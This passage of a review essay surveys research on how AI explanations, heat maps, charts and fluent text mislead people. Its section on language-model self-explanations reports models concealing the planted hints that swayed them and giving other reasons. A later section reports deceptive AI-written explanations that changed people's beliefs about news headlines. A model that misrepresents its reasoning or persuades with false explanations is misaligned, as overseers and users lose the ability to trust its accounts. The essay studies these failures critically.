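The third reason is trust. A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept a particular prediction. The paper supports this by reanalysing a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumours on 25 brain scans. The evidence is indirect, because surgeons who already agreed with the system may have found its heat map more plausible for that reason. People can also accept a single prediction without having good grounds to trust the system. One convincing explanation of a serious mistake can destroy trust built over months.

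Trust of this kind does not improve decisions either. Imagine an AI system that is right in 80% of cases and a person who is right in 70%. If explanations lead the person to accept 90% of the system's answers, regardless of who is right, their joint accuracy is:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

This average cannot exceed the system's own 80%, however persuasive the explanations are. Suppose instead that the person accepts 95% of the system's right answers but only half of its wrong ones, and decides the remaining cases alone, with errors unrelated to the system's. Out of 100 cases, they get 76 right by accepting correct answers and about 10 more by deciding alone, for a total of roughly 86. The paper generalizes both results by proving that the team can be more accurate than both the person and the system only if explanations help people accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

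The remaining reasons treat human explanations as the standard, but an explanation of a model should be checked against what the model actually does. People judge each other's explanations against what they know, and a doctor's labels are the right standard for a model learning to recognise tumours, but the doctor's reasoning is not the standard for explaining how the model reached its answer. A model with plausible explanations may also have learned sensible features. Training a model to use such features can improve it, but choosing a different explanation method for the same model cannot.

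Finally, people expect good reasons to go with correct conclusions. This is sensible between honest people, but most explanation methods aren't designed to meet that expectation. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same researchers found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

An explanation that people can follow may be useful even if they didn't expect it. A loan officer who sees that three dependents lowered the risk may ignore the chart, which is a real drawback. But the officer can understand the −7, and a method that produced only expected explanations would never prompt anyone to check the data. The paper still gives plausibility a limited role: developers should measure whether explanations look less plausible when predictions are wrong. For 16 methods applied to brain tumour scans, the correlation between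 plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was only around 0.3 to 0.4.

### How faithfully language models explain themselves

Researchers use the term self-explanation for the reasons a language model gives for its own answer, whether in a rationale or a reasoning trace. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Models learn to produce coherent, helpful and often agreeable text, and these qualities make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

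Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". Models of the time then chose "(A)" more often and gave other reasons for their choice. A later test, summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

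Such tests check whether a model mentions one planted influence. They do not measure how much its explanations reveal about ordinary decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to measure that directly. A model would decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would say about a real patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

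NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much an explanation reduces the predictors' error rate. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 30, or 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

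Explanations also helped more when they came from the model itself than from another model, even a stronger one, that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues think real introspection is unlikely, because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate view of how it reached that answer. The two positions may be compatible. The tendencies that lead a model to an answer could also shape the reasons it gives, which would then help an observer even without introspection.

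Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Most of the failures do not look like hidden prejudice, however. In the income task, changes to education and occupation raised the rate of misleading explanations, while changes to sex and race made no difference. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task.

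All the predictors in that experiment were AI systems, so it doesn't show whether people benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and the answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it.

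Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, but it is still far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy. A gain of two percentage points in a small sample is weak support for Hong and Roth's description of the explanations as helpful to users.

The participants' comments show that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also settled the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't help settle it. One participant dropped a correct prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, taking it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. AI judges improved much more than people in the same study, by about 15 or 30 points depending on the judge.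 On the questions that both answered, the judges and people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about the results of Mayne and colleagues, although their models and questions were different.

### What wrong explanations do to people

An AI system can give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. For *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six photographs alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. The AI system's advice was always correct, but some explanations were incorrect. These linked features visible in the photograph to the wrong style, so a quick look at the building would not reveal the error.

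| Support during the main task | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the support lasted, people with incorrect explanations did worse than people with correct ones (p = .021), but not significantly worse than people who got only the advice. Afterwards, the incorrect-explanation group was less able to describe the styles than the advice-only group (p = .046). This is the study's best evidence that people learned wrong ideas. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

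The evidence that people then classified buildings less accurately is weaker. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% could be chance (p = .085). An earlier version of *Don't Be Fooled* counted this result as support for the hypothesis, but the journal version does not. Its abstract still describes impaired procedural knowledge, meaning the ability to do the task. Even the group with incorrect explanations did better than it had on its first six photographs. These people seem to have missed the benefit of an explanation, and some perhaps came away with a false idea of the styles, but the experiment does not show that they kept using a wrong procedure.

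The damage is greater when the explanation supports a wrong answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had people rate news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read feedback from an AI system, and revise their ratings if they wished. Some people got only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also got a reason. Each person received both honest and deceptive feedback. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is false because…", and the researchers checked and selected them.

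The published results for headlines cover 589 participants and 11,780 ratings. An earlier abstract gives 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, probably because it included a parallel experiment with trivia statements.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People received the same wrong verdicts with or without explanations, so the additional changes came from the explanations.

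Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not part of their registered plan and is harder to interpret, because honest explanations often confirm what someone already suspects, which leaves less room for the rating to move. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that the deceptive arguments were better.

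Logically invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (p = .02). The researchers called an explanation invalid if it could be true without the verdict being true. In an invented example, a headline says that a minister closed a factory, and the explanation reads "This is true because the minister visited the factory." The researchers found no significant difference for true headlines (p = .13), so readers who spot a bad argument for a false story may still be persuaded by one to doubt a true story.

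People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected by deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew more about the topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading one. Current models write far more fluently than GPT-3 did, so the study probably does not overstate how persuasive such text can be. It measured beliefs only immediately after the feedback, so it cannot show how long they lasted.

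These explanations were arguments about the news and did not claim to describe how the system had reached its verdict. Catching them requires checking the facts. A test of faithfulness would not have caught them, because an AI system can faithfully report false reasons.

### Tests of faithfulness and stated omissions

When an explanation does claim to describe a model, the usual test is again to erase what the explanation names and see whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues list several ways this test can fail with language models. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and deleting a comma can change its answer. It may also still classify a review as positive after someone has removed every positive word, because it fills the gap using what it learned in training. A lender could account for some of this by running each version several times and comparing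 the effect of removing the applicant's income with the effect of a harmless edit.

Another weakness of planted hints as a test is that newer models are swayed by fewer of them, so a good result may mean only that the hints no longer work. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no workable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

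Checking a text against a separate calculation is easier. For language models that turn SHAP values into sentences, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the output to a fixed structure and adding a verification step. In the loan case, a simple program could compare each reason with the sign of its contribution and reject the sentence that lists the three dependents as a reason against the loan. The check would not detect faults in the SHAP values.

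Deliberate tampering is also detectable to some extent. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes an experiment in which altered text highlights fooled people in a group of 200, while a trained classifier could detect even small alterations. Anyone with access to the model can also recompute the explanation, but an applicant with only a refusal letter can't use either method.

The easiest way to fix a selective explanation is to add a label describing what it leaves out, such as "Two of three contributions shown; the third raised the risk". But a sender can only disclose omissions it knows about, and one that intends to deceive won't disclose them. The success of the exhaustive route adviser suggests that showing everything doesn't solve the problem either. Masters and colleagues recommend showing only relevant information and keeping the full data available on request. Their plain table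 followed this approach, but it still led some people to choose a slower route because the recommendation itself was wrong.

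## How heat maps, charts and numbers mislead

Even if the lender chooses the right content and calculates it faithfully, the way it is displayed can still mislead the loan officer. Software shows each value as a colour, a position or a length. The officer groups and ranks these marks by eye, then reads a cause or a reason into the pattern.

### How values become marks

Many heat maps scale their colours separately for each picture. The software divides every value by the largest one, so the most influential region always gets the full colour:

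cᵢ = |aᵢ| / max |a|

Here aᵢ is the influence of region i on the prediction, and cᵢ is the strength of its colour, from 0 to 1. Suppose the net pay box on a scanned payslip changed the predicted risk by 6 points and the employer's logo changed it by 0.6. The box gets a colour strength of 1 and the logo gets 0.1. On another payslip the influences might be only 0.1 and 0.01 points, because the model hardly used the document, but the officer would see the same two colours. The formula also drops the minus signs, so the colour doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered the risk. A single scale for all applicants would make the two payslips look different, but many maps would then be almost blank.

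People also read some marks more precisely than others. William Cleveland and Robert McGill proposed in 1984 that viewers judge positions along a shared scale best, followed by lengths, then areas, and finally shading and colour. An officer can see on a bar chart that the bar for −10 is longer than the bar for −7, but could hardly tell the two values apart as shades of green. Comparisons take effort even in a good chart. Zacks and Franconeri (2020) describe them as slow and guided by attention and previous experience, so they advise designers to show the important message as a pattern that viewers can easily pick out.

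The type of mark used in a chart can affect what readers conclude. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work in which people saw the average heights of Americans and Dutch people. Many concluded from two bars that the Dutch are taller, but when a line joined the same two values, people were more likely to conclude that a person gets taller by becoming more Dutch. Bars that show averages also lead viewers to think a data point inside the bar is more likely than one equally far outside it. If this bias carries over to attribution charts, an officer who knows that the −7 is only an estimate would think the true value is more likely to be −6 than −8.

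### Saliency maps mark where, not why

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a saliency map, which highlights the relevant parts of an input, does not show how the model used them. In Rudin's 2019 example, which uses a photograph of a husky, the saliency map for the answer "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A viewer who sees only the husky map may find it convincing because they assume that the model looked at the dog's face and recognised a dog. The similarity of the flute map shows that little of this explanation came from the map itself.

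Highlights can affect people even when they carry no information. In Lai and Tan's experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, people followed the machine's prediction more often when it came with randomly highlighted words than when it came alone. Some of a heat map's effect may therefore come from its mere presence. Random highlights are a bad reason to trust a machine, but this machine was far better than the participants at the task, so following it more often usually made their answers more accurate.

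Pafla and colleagues collected 156 explanations from 40 people, who marked or described the evidence for an answer in a passage of text. Another 136 people then used human or machine explanations to judge an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong by design. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine highlights. But the more they trusted the AI system and liked its explanations, the worse they performed. They performed best with integrated gradients, the lowest-rated machine method, though the differences in performance between explanation types were not significant. Suspicion helps when a system is wrong half the time, so the link between trust and poor performance would probably be weaker, or even reversed, with a more accurate system.

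### Do pictures make claims more credible?

Like a saliency map, a brain scan in a newspaper puts coloured patches on a grey picture, based on a calculation that the viewer never sees. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, tested whether such scans make research seem more credible. They gave 156 students three invented articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only. One article concluded that watching television improves maths skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, which doesn't follow. Students agreed more that an article's reasoning made sense when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture, though the standardised effect size was small (0.26).

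Their second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with another colourful map of brain activity and found an effect of 0.20. This result is weak because its t-value of 1.85 is below the usual two-sided threshold of about 1.98. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. The brain image increased their agreement with the article's conclusion by 0.40 standard deviations.

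The largest of these effects nearly disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with the BBC article and 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. They did not repeat the comparison with bar graphs, but it would be odd if a brain image were clearly more persuasive than a bar graph and barely more persuasive than no picture.

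Neuroscience language had more influence than brain images. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience language made bad explanations more satisfying. Across the original study and five replications combined, the language raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The BBC article already contained such language, so adding a picture may have had little further effect.

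Ordinary photographs can make a statement seem truer. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) describes experiments in which people judged whether trivia statements were true, such as the statement that macadamia nuts and peaches belong to the same evolutionary family. People judged the statements true more often when a photograph came with them, even though a photograph of macadamia nuts, for example, is no evidence either way. Other researchers have replicated this effect several times.

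Michael and colleagues suspect that a picture helps when viewers can connect it to something they already know, which few people can do with the frontal lobes. If they are right, a heat map on a photograph of a dog should persuade more people than one on an X-ray, except among radiologists. This is a guess about heat maps. People often cite the brain-image experiments as evidence that such pictures are persuasive, but those experiments now give little reason to expect a large effect.

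### Bars that look like causes

The usual mistake with an attribution chart is to read a bar as a cause in the world or as advice. In the LendingClub model of AlMarri and colleagues, a higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of repayment. A chart for one borrower could therefore show a high interest rate as a bar in the borrower's favour. That bar describes how the model calculated its prediction and does not show what a higher rate would do to the borrower, so it is not a reason to ask for one.

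Xiong and colleagues measured how readily people draw causal conclusions from charts that show only correlations. In their first experiment, 136 people saw the same 100 pairs of values, with a correlation of 0.6, in four formats. The labels changed with each format, so a person might see breakfasts and school grades as a bar graph, and murders and Internet Explorer use as a scatter plot. Participants wrote their conclusions and then rated, from 0 to 100, a causal claim such as that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

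| Format | Average agreement with the causal claim | Responses with a causal conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bar graph with two bars | 76.6 | 33.8% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39.0% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% |

Agreement was high in every format. The plausibility of the claim mattered about ten times as much as the format (partial η², a measure of the share of variation that a factor explains, was 0.274 for plausibility and 0.026 for format). Everyone who drew a causal conclusion assumed the variable on the horizontal axis was the cause.

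In the first experiment, the bar graph sorted the data into two groups, while the scatter plot showed every point. To test the effect of grouping separately from that of chart type, Xiong and colleagues showed 129 other people charts with abstract labels and data in 2, 8 or 16 groups. Average agreement with a causal claim was 84.8 with two groups, 83.0 with eight and 63.7 with sixteen. Bars scored slightly lower than lines or dots. In a third experiment, with ungrouped data, bars again scored lowest (43.2, against 52.0 for lines and 55.5 for dots). Grouping therefore probably explains much of the high rating for bars in the first experiment.

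Averages hide the scatter in the data, which makes a relationship look tighter than it is. Participants' agreement that the variables were correlated at all also fell, from 92.3 with two groups to 69.8 with sixteen. Part of the apparent causal illusion may therefore come from people seeing a stronger relationship. Xiong and colleagues also suspect that a two-bar graph is a special case because it resembles the result of a controlled experiment, and two participants did mention experiments. But the second study doesn't fit this idea well, since an eight-bar graph got a higher causal rating (89.4) than a two-bar graph (72.8).

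An attribution chart also condenses a lot of variation into a few bars, since each SHAP value is an average. It seems reasonable to expect readers to infer causation from such a chart too, although the participants in these experiments saw plain data, not explanations of a model.

Professional training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more as they used SHAP and a type of model whose parts can be plotted directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data, including replacing some high earners' ages with 38, the average, which produced a spike at 38 in the plot of age against predicted income. One participant couldn't say why that age should matter, but accepted that it did because the plot showed it. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots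 showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. People who build models use such tools partly to find faults like this one, which they can miss if they take the plots at face value.

### Why chart makers do not notice

Designers may not foresee these misreadings because they already know what their charts mean. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of imagining what a less informed person would see or think. In a well-known demonstration, people who tapped the rhythms of familiar songs estimated that listeners would recognise about half of them, but the listeners recognised about 3%.

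*The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication* describes a similar test with graphs. Each student read one of three stories about an election campaign, each of which made a different part of a polling graph important. The students were then clearly told to ignore the story and predict what people who had never heard it would notice in the same graph.

The 18 students in the first experiment expected others to notice the features mentioned in the story they had heard. On a scale from 0 to 5, they predicted an average prominence of 2.6 for these features and 0.9 for the others (effect size r = 0.95). The researchers had highlighted the features while telling the story. Without the highlighting, 29 new students predicted averages of 2.5 and 1.8, a smaller gap (r = 0.40). With narrower instructions and the highlighting restored, 21 students predicted averages of 3.3 and 1.8 (r = 0.69).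 The researchers found the same tendency in 17 students with a bar graph.

These are small samples, and the students had learned the story only minutes before. A designer who has worked on a chart for months may be more affected, or may have learned from earlier complaints. In the loan example, the designers know the bars start from the average risk of 32%. An officer who has the 15% approval threshold in mind may assume they start at 15%, and the designers would find it hard to discover this mistake without showing the chart to someone who had not worked on it.

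### Faith in numbers

Numbers can mislead even without a chart. In a case study that Ehsan and Riedl use to illustrate explainability pitfalls, people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots took identical actions, but one gave reasons for them, one only announced them, and one displayed its Q-values. A Q-value is a learning system's estimate of how much reward an action will bring, but the researchers did not tell the participants this. If the robot displayed 8.2 for "forward" and 3.1 for "left", even someone who knew what the numbers meant could tell only that it preferred to go forward, not that a boulder was coming from the left.

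Participants with a background in AI found the robot that presented numbers the hardest to understand, but still voted it more intelligent. They associated numbers with logical thinking, and many expected to be able to act on them later. Participants without that background saw their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. A warning such as "these numbers do not give reasons" might correct the first group's expectations without making the second group any less impressed.

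The researchers included the numbers as a baseline for comparison and did not expect them to win trust, so the result is a pitfall rather than a *dark pattern*, which is a design meant to trick users. A company that read the study and added meaningless numbers to its product to win trust would turn the pitfall into a dark pattern, although users would see the same screen. The study recorded what people thought of the robots, so it is evidence of misplaced trust but does not show that anyone would have followed bad advice.

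### Argument graphs for language models

Some developers have tried to make language models' long rationales easier to check by drawing them as diagrams. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a rationale into an argument map. Boxes hold the premises, intermediate conclusions and final answer, and coloured lines show which boxes support or contradict others. Each box contains only a few words, and the full sentence appears when the user points at it. For comparison, GPT-5.4 wrote out the same reasoning as text with headings and bullet points, so only the format differed.

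Each of the 204 participants saw one format and one kind of problem. The verbal problems included working out when someone could have gone to the park, given a timetable of the person's other activities. The visual problems were grids of shapes with one missing. Participants answered 15 problems, and after each answer they read a rationale and could change their answer. Five of the rationales supported a wrong answer. The table shows how the results with graphs differed from those with text.

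| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a wrong AI answer | −14.4 percentage points | No clear difference |
| Rejected a right AI answer | No clear difference | +18.6 percentage points |
| Replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one | +12.7 percentage points | −23.3 percentage points |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Perceived effort, from 1 to 7 | +0.53 | +0.94 |

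On verbal problems, the graph helped people correct an average of about 0.6 more of the five errors. On visual problems, it led them to reject an average of about 1.9 more of the ten right answers and correct about 1.2 fewer errors. The evidence for this harm is also stronger (p-values below .001) than the evidence for the overall verbal benefits (p = .033 and .040). The evidence of a benefit was stronger for hard verbal problems, where people with the graph followed wrong answers 19.9 points less often and corrected them 18.2 points more often (both p = .002). The graph made no clear difference on easy verbal problems.

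Participants gave higher ratings to the format that served them worse. With verbal problems, people who used the graph were less satisfied, found it less usable and thought they had learned less than people who used the text. With visual problems, the graph group was more satisfied and rated its format as more engaging (by 0.99 points) and more helpful (by 0.68 points), but also as more tiring. Wang and colleagues call this pattern a preference, but no participant in this experiment compared the two formats, so the word here means a difference between the ratings of separate groups.

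Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by how well the format fits the task. A verbal argument consists of steps, and the graph puts each step in its own box, so people can inspect a faulty one. For a puzzle made of shapes, the graph turns the picture into statements, which people must read while keeping the shapes in mind. Participants also spent less time on visual problems with the graph (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds), and the researchers suggest that the graph gave them a false sense of understanding. This is less convincing, because people who think they understand a rationale should accept it more readily, but these participants rejected more right answers.

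The kind of error may also have mattered. When the researchers checked rationales for wrong answers, the most common error in verbal problems was a faulty conclusion from valid evidence, while in visual problems it was false or invented evidence. A graph lays out the conclusions, but readers have to check the original picture to see that a claim about a shape is false. The kind of error cannot explain why people rejected more right answers, so a poor fit between graph and puzzle probably matters as well.

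In verbal problems, people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking followed wrong answers 19.5 points less often with the graph (p = .024), which had no reliable effect on everyone else. Across the whole experiment, however, people who reported more of this enjoyment also showed a larger increase in rejecting right answers when they used the graph. The graph may have made them more critical in general as well as better at finding errors.

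### Repairs that have evidence

Matching the format to the task has the most direct support, though only from this one experiment. A lender could show an argument graph when an AI system applies several written rules to an application, and highlight the relevant figure on the payslip when the question is whether the system read it correctly. Wang and colleagues recommend anchoring explanations of visual tasks in the original image, and some participants asked for this, but the experiment did not test it. Highlighting alone would also share a saliency map's problem of not showing why a region matters. A designer who chose between graph and text by satisfaction scores would have made the wrong choice for both kinds of problem.

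Some evidence supports showing uncertainty. Ma points out that a model's confidence in a prediction does not explain it, but can help people decide whether to rely on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability, but did not improve the decisions they made with it.

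A confidence score also doesn't show how certain the bars of an attribution chart are. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, tested animations that show one possible result after another. The animations helped people judge trends in ordinary data, and a similar one could show how much a bar's value, such as −7, changes from one estimate to the next.

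Stating what a picture does not show is the easiest fix, but it has the least evidence behind it. A caption might read "Colour marks where the model was sensitive, not why". Xiong and colleagues leave testing such notes to future experiments and think it is too early for firm design guidelines. Their study also gives a reason to doubt that the notes would work, because some participants who knew the phrase "correlation is not causation" misunderstood it and used it to deny that the data showed any correlation.

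A display can instead show the answer to the question viewers are likely to ask. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) notes that the causal illusion appeared with every type of chart, so changing the chart type will not remove it. It proposes counterfactuals as a remedy. Ehsan and Riedl likewise suggest what-if questions, to make users think before they accept an explanation, but have not tested them on the robot's numbers. The loan chart could show the prediction for an income of €40,000 next to the income bar.

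## How fluent text, long answers and visible reasoning mislead

If the lender replaces its loan chart with a written explanation, officers can no longer misread the bars and colours. But text can also persuade people through features that have little to do with its accuracy, such as its length or how sure it sounds.

### Does any reason persuade?

One such feature is the mere presence of a reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether a reason needs to contain any information to get people to agree to a request. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The researchers called this empty reason "placebic", from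 "placebo". They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues explain the result by saying that people follow a script, a familiar sequence they go through without attending to the details. When a stranger asks for a small favour and gives a reason, the script is to agree. When the favour is big, people listen to the reason, so an empty reason no longer persuades them.

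The evidence from this famous study is thin. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement from 9 people out of 15 to 14 out of 15, and a man who knew the hypothesis ran half of the sessions. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that across both sizes of favour the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. He adds that popular accounts usually leave out the big favours, where the empty reason made no difference.

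A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people did pay attention to the content of the reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one their original study is known for.

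Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, but with about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a considerable difference.

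Other experiments from the same period found that poor explanations can lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A thesis by Papenmeier at the University of Twente likewise found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust, and that good explanations did not make people trust a bad classifier.

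Language models rarely give reasons as empty as "because I have to make copies", but their worst explanations have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call these "bogus explanations" in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They asked 80 people to guess from the lyrics and a 20-second clip whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which were right half of the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction. The researchers produced each reason by picking a random line of the lyrics, telling ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asking it for an explanation.

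People who read the bogus reasons were no more likely to switch to the system's answer. Seven of the 40 did so at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only the predictions. In a questionnaire that only 31 people completed, those who had read the reasons reported slightly more trust. Neither difference was statistically significant, and participants may have kept their answers because they had already committed to them.

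Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had said that the system had data only on the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant mentioned this discrepancy in their comments, which is more worrying than the numbers. People may trust the system less when they notice a bad reason, but a bogus reason can be hard to notice.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

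The best test of the effect of adding an explanation to an answer is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from an invented language model called Theta, which was wrong half of the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, which ChatGPT had written in 2024, and whether it had links to three sources.

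| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When there were no sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings were no guide to whether an answer was right.

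Explanations also discouraged people from asking follow-up questions, which are one of the easiest ways to discover an error. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it added an explanation, 27.6% did.

Sources had a better effect, lowering agreement with wrong answers and raising it with right ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Part of this gap may exist because careful people click more. The links were all real and relevant, whereas fake or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

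An explanation may still be worth adding to sources. Adding one increased agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7, compared with sources alone. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the explanation would improve their overall accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. They would still find it harder to spot the remaining errors.

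Some explanations contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not (p = .002). Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which appeared in only three of ChatGPT's explanations, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

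### Fluent accounts of what a system never saw

Psychologists think fluent text persuades partly because people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this in 1999 by printing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the readable statements true slightly more often.

Language models almost always write fluently, so it is harder to vary their fluency alone. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, compared fluent explanations with none, using systems that answer questions about pictures. They removed the colour from some pictures before the systems processed them, but participants always saw the originals. For these pictures, the researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so the missing colour was the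 likely cause of each error. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. All rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5.

The researchers hoped that explanations would help people discover the defect. Instead, average ratings across the systems rose when explanations were added, from 1.7 to 2.2 for recognising colours, from 2.2 to 2.8 for recognising shapes, and from 1.7 to 2.0 for overall competence. The ratings stayed low because participants could see that the answers were wrong. "Illusion of competence" is a strong term for a change of this size.

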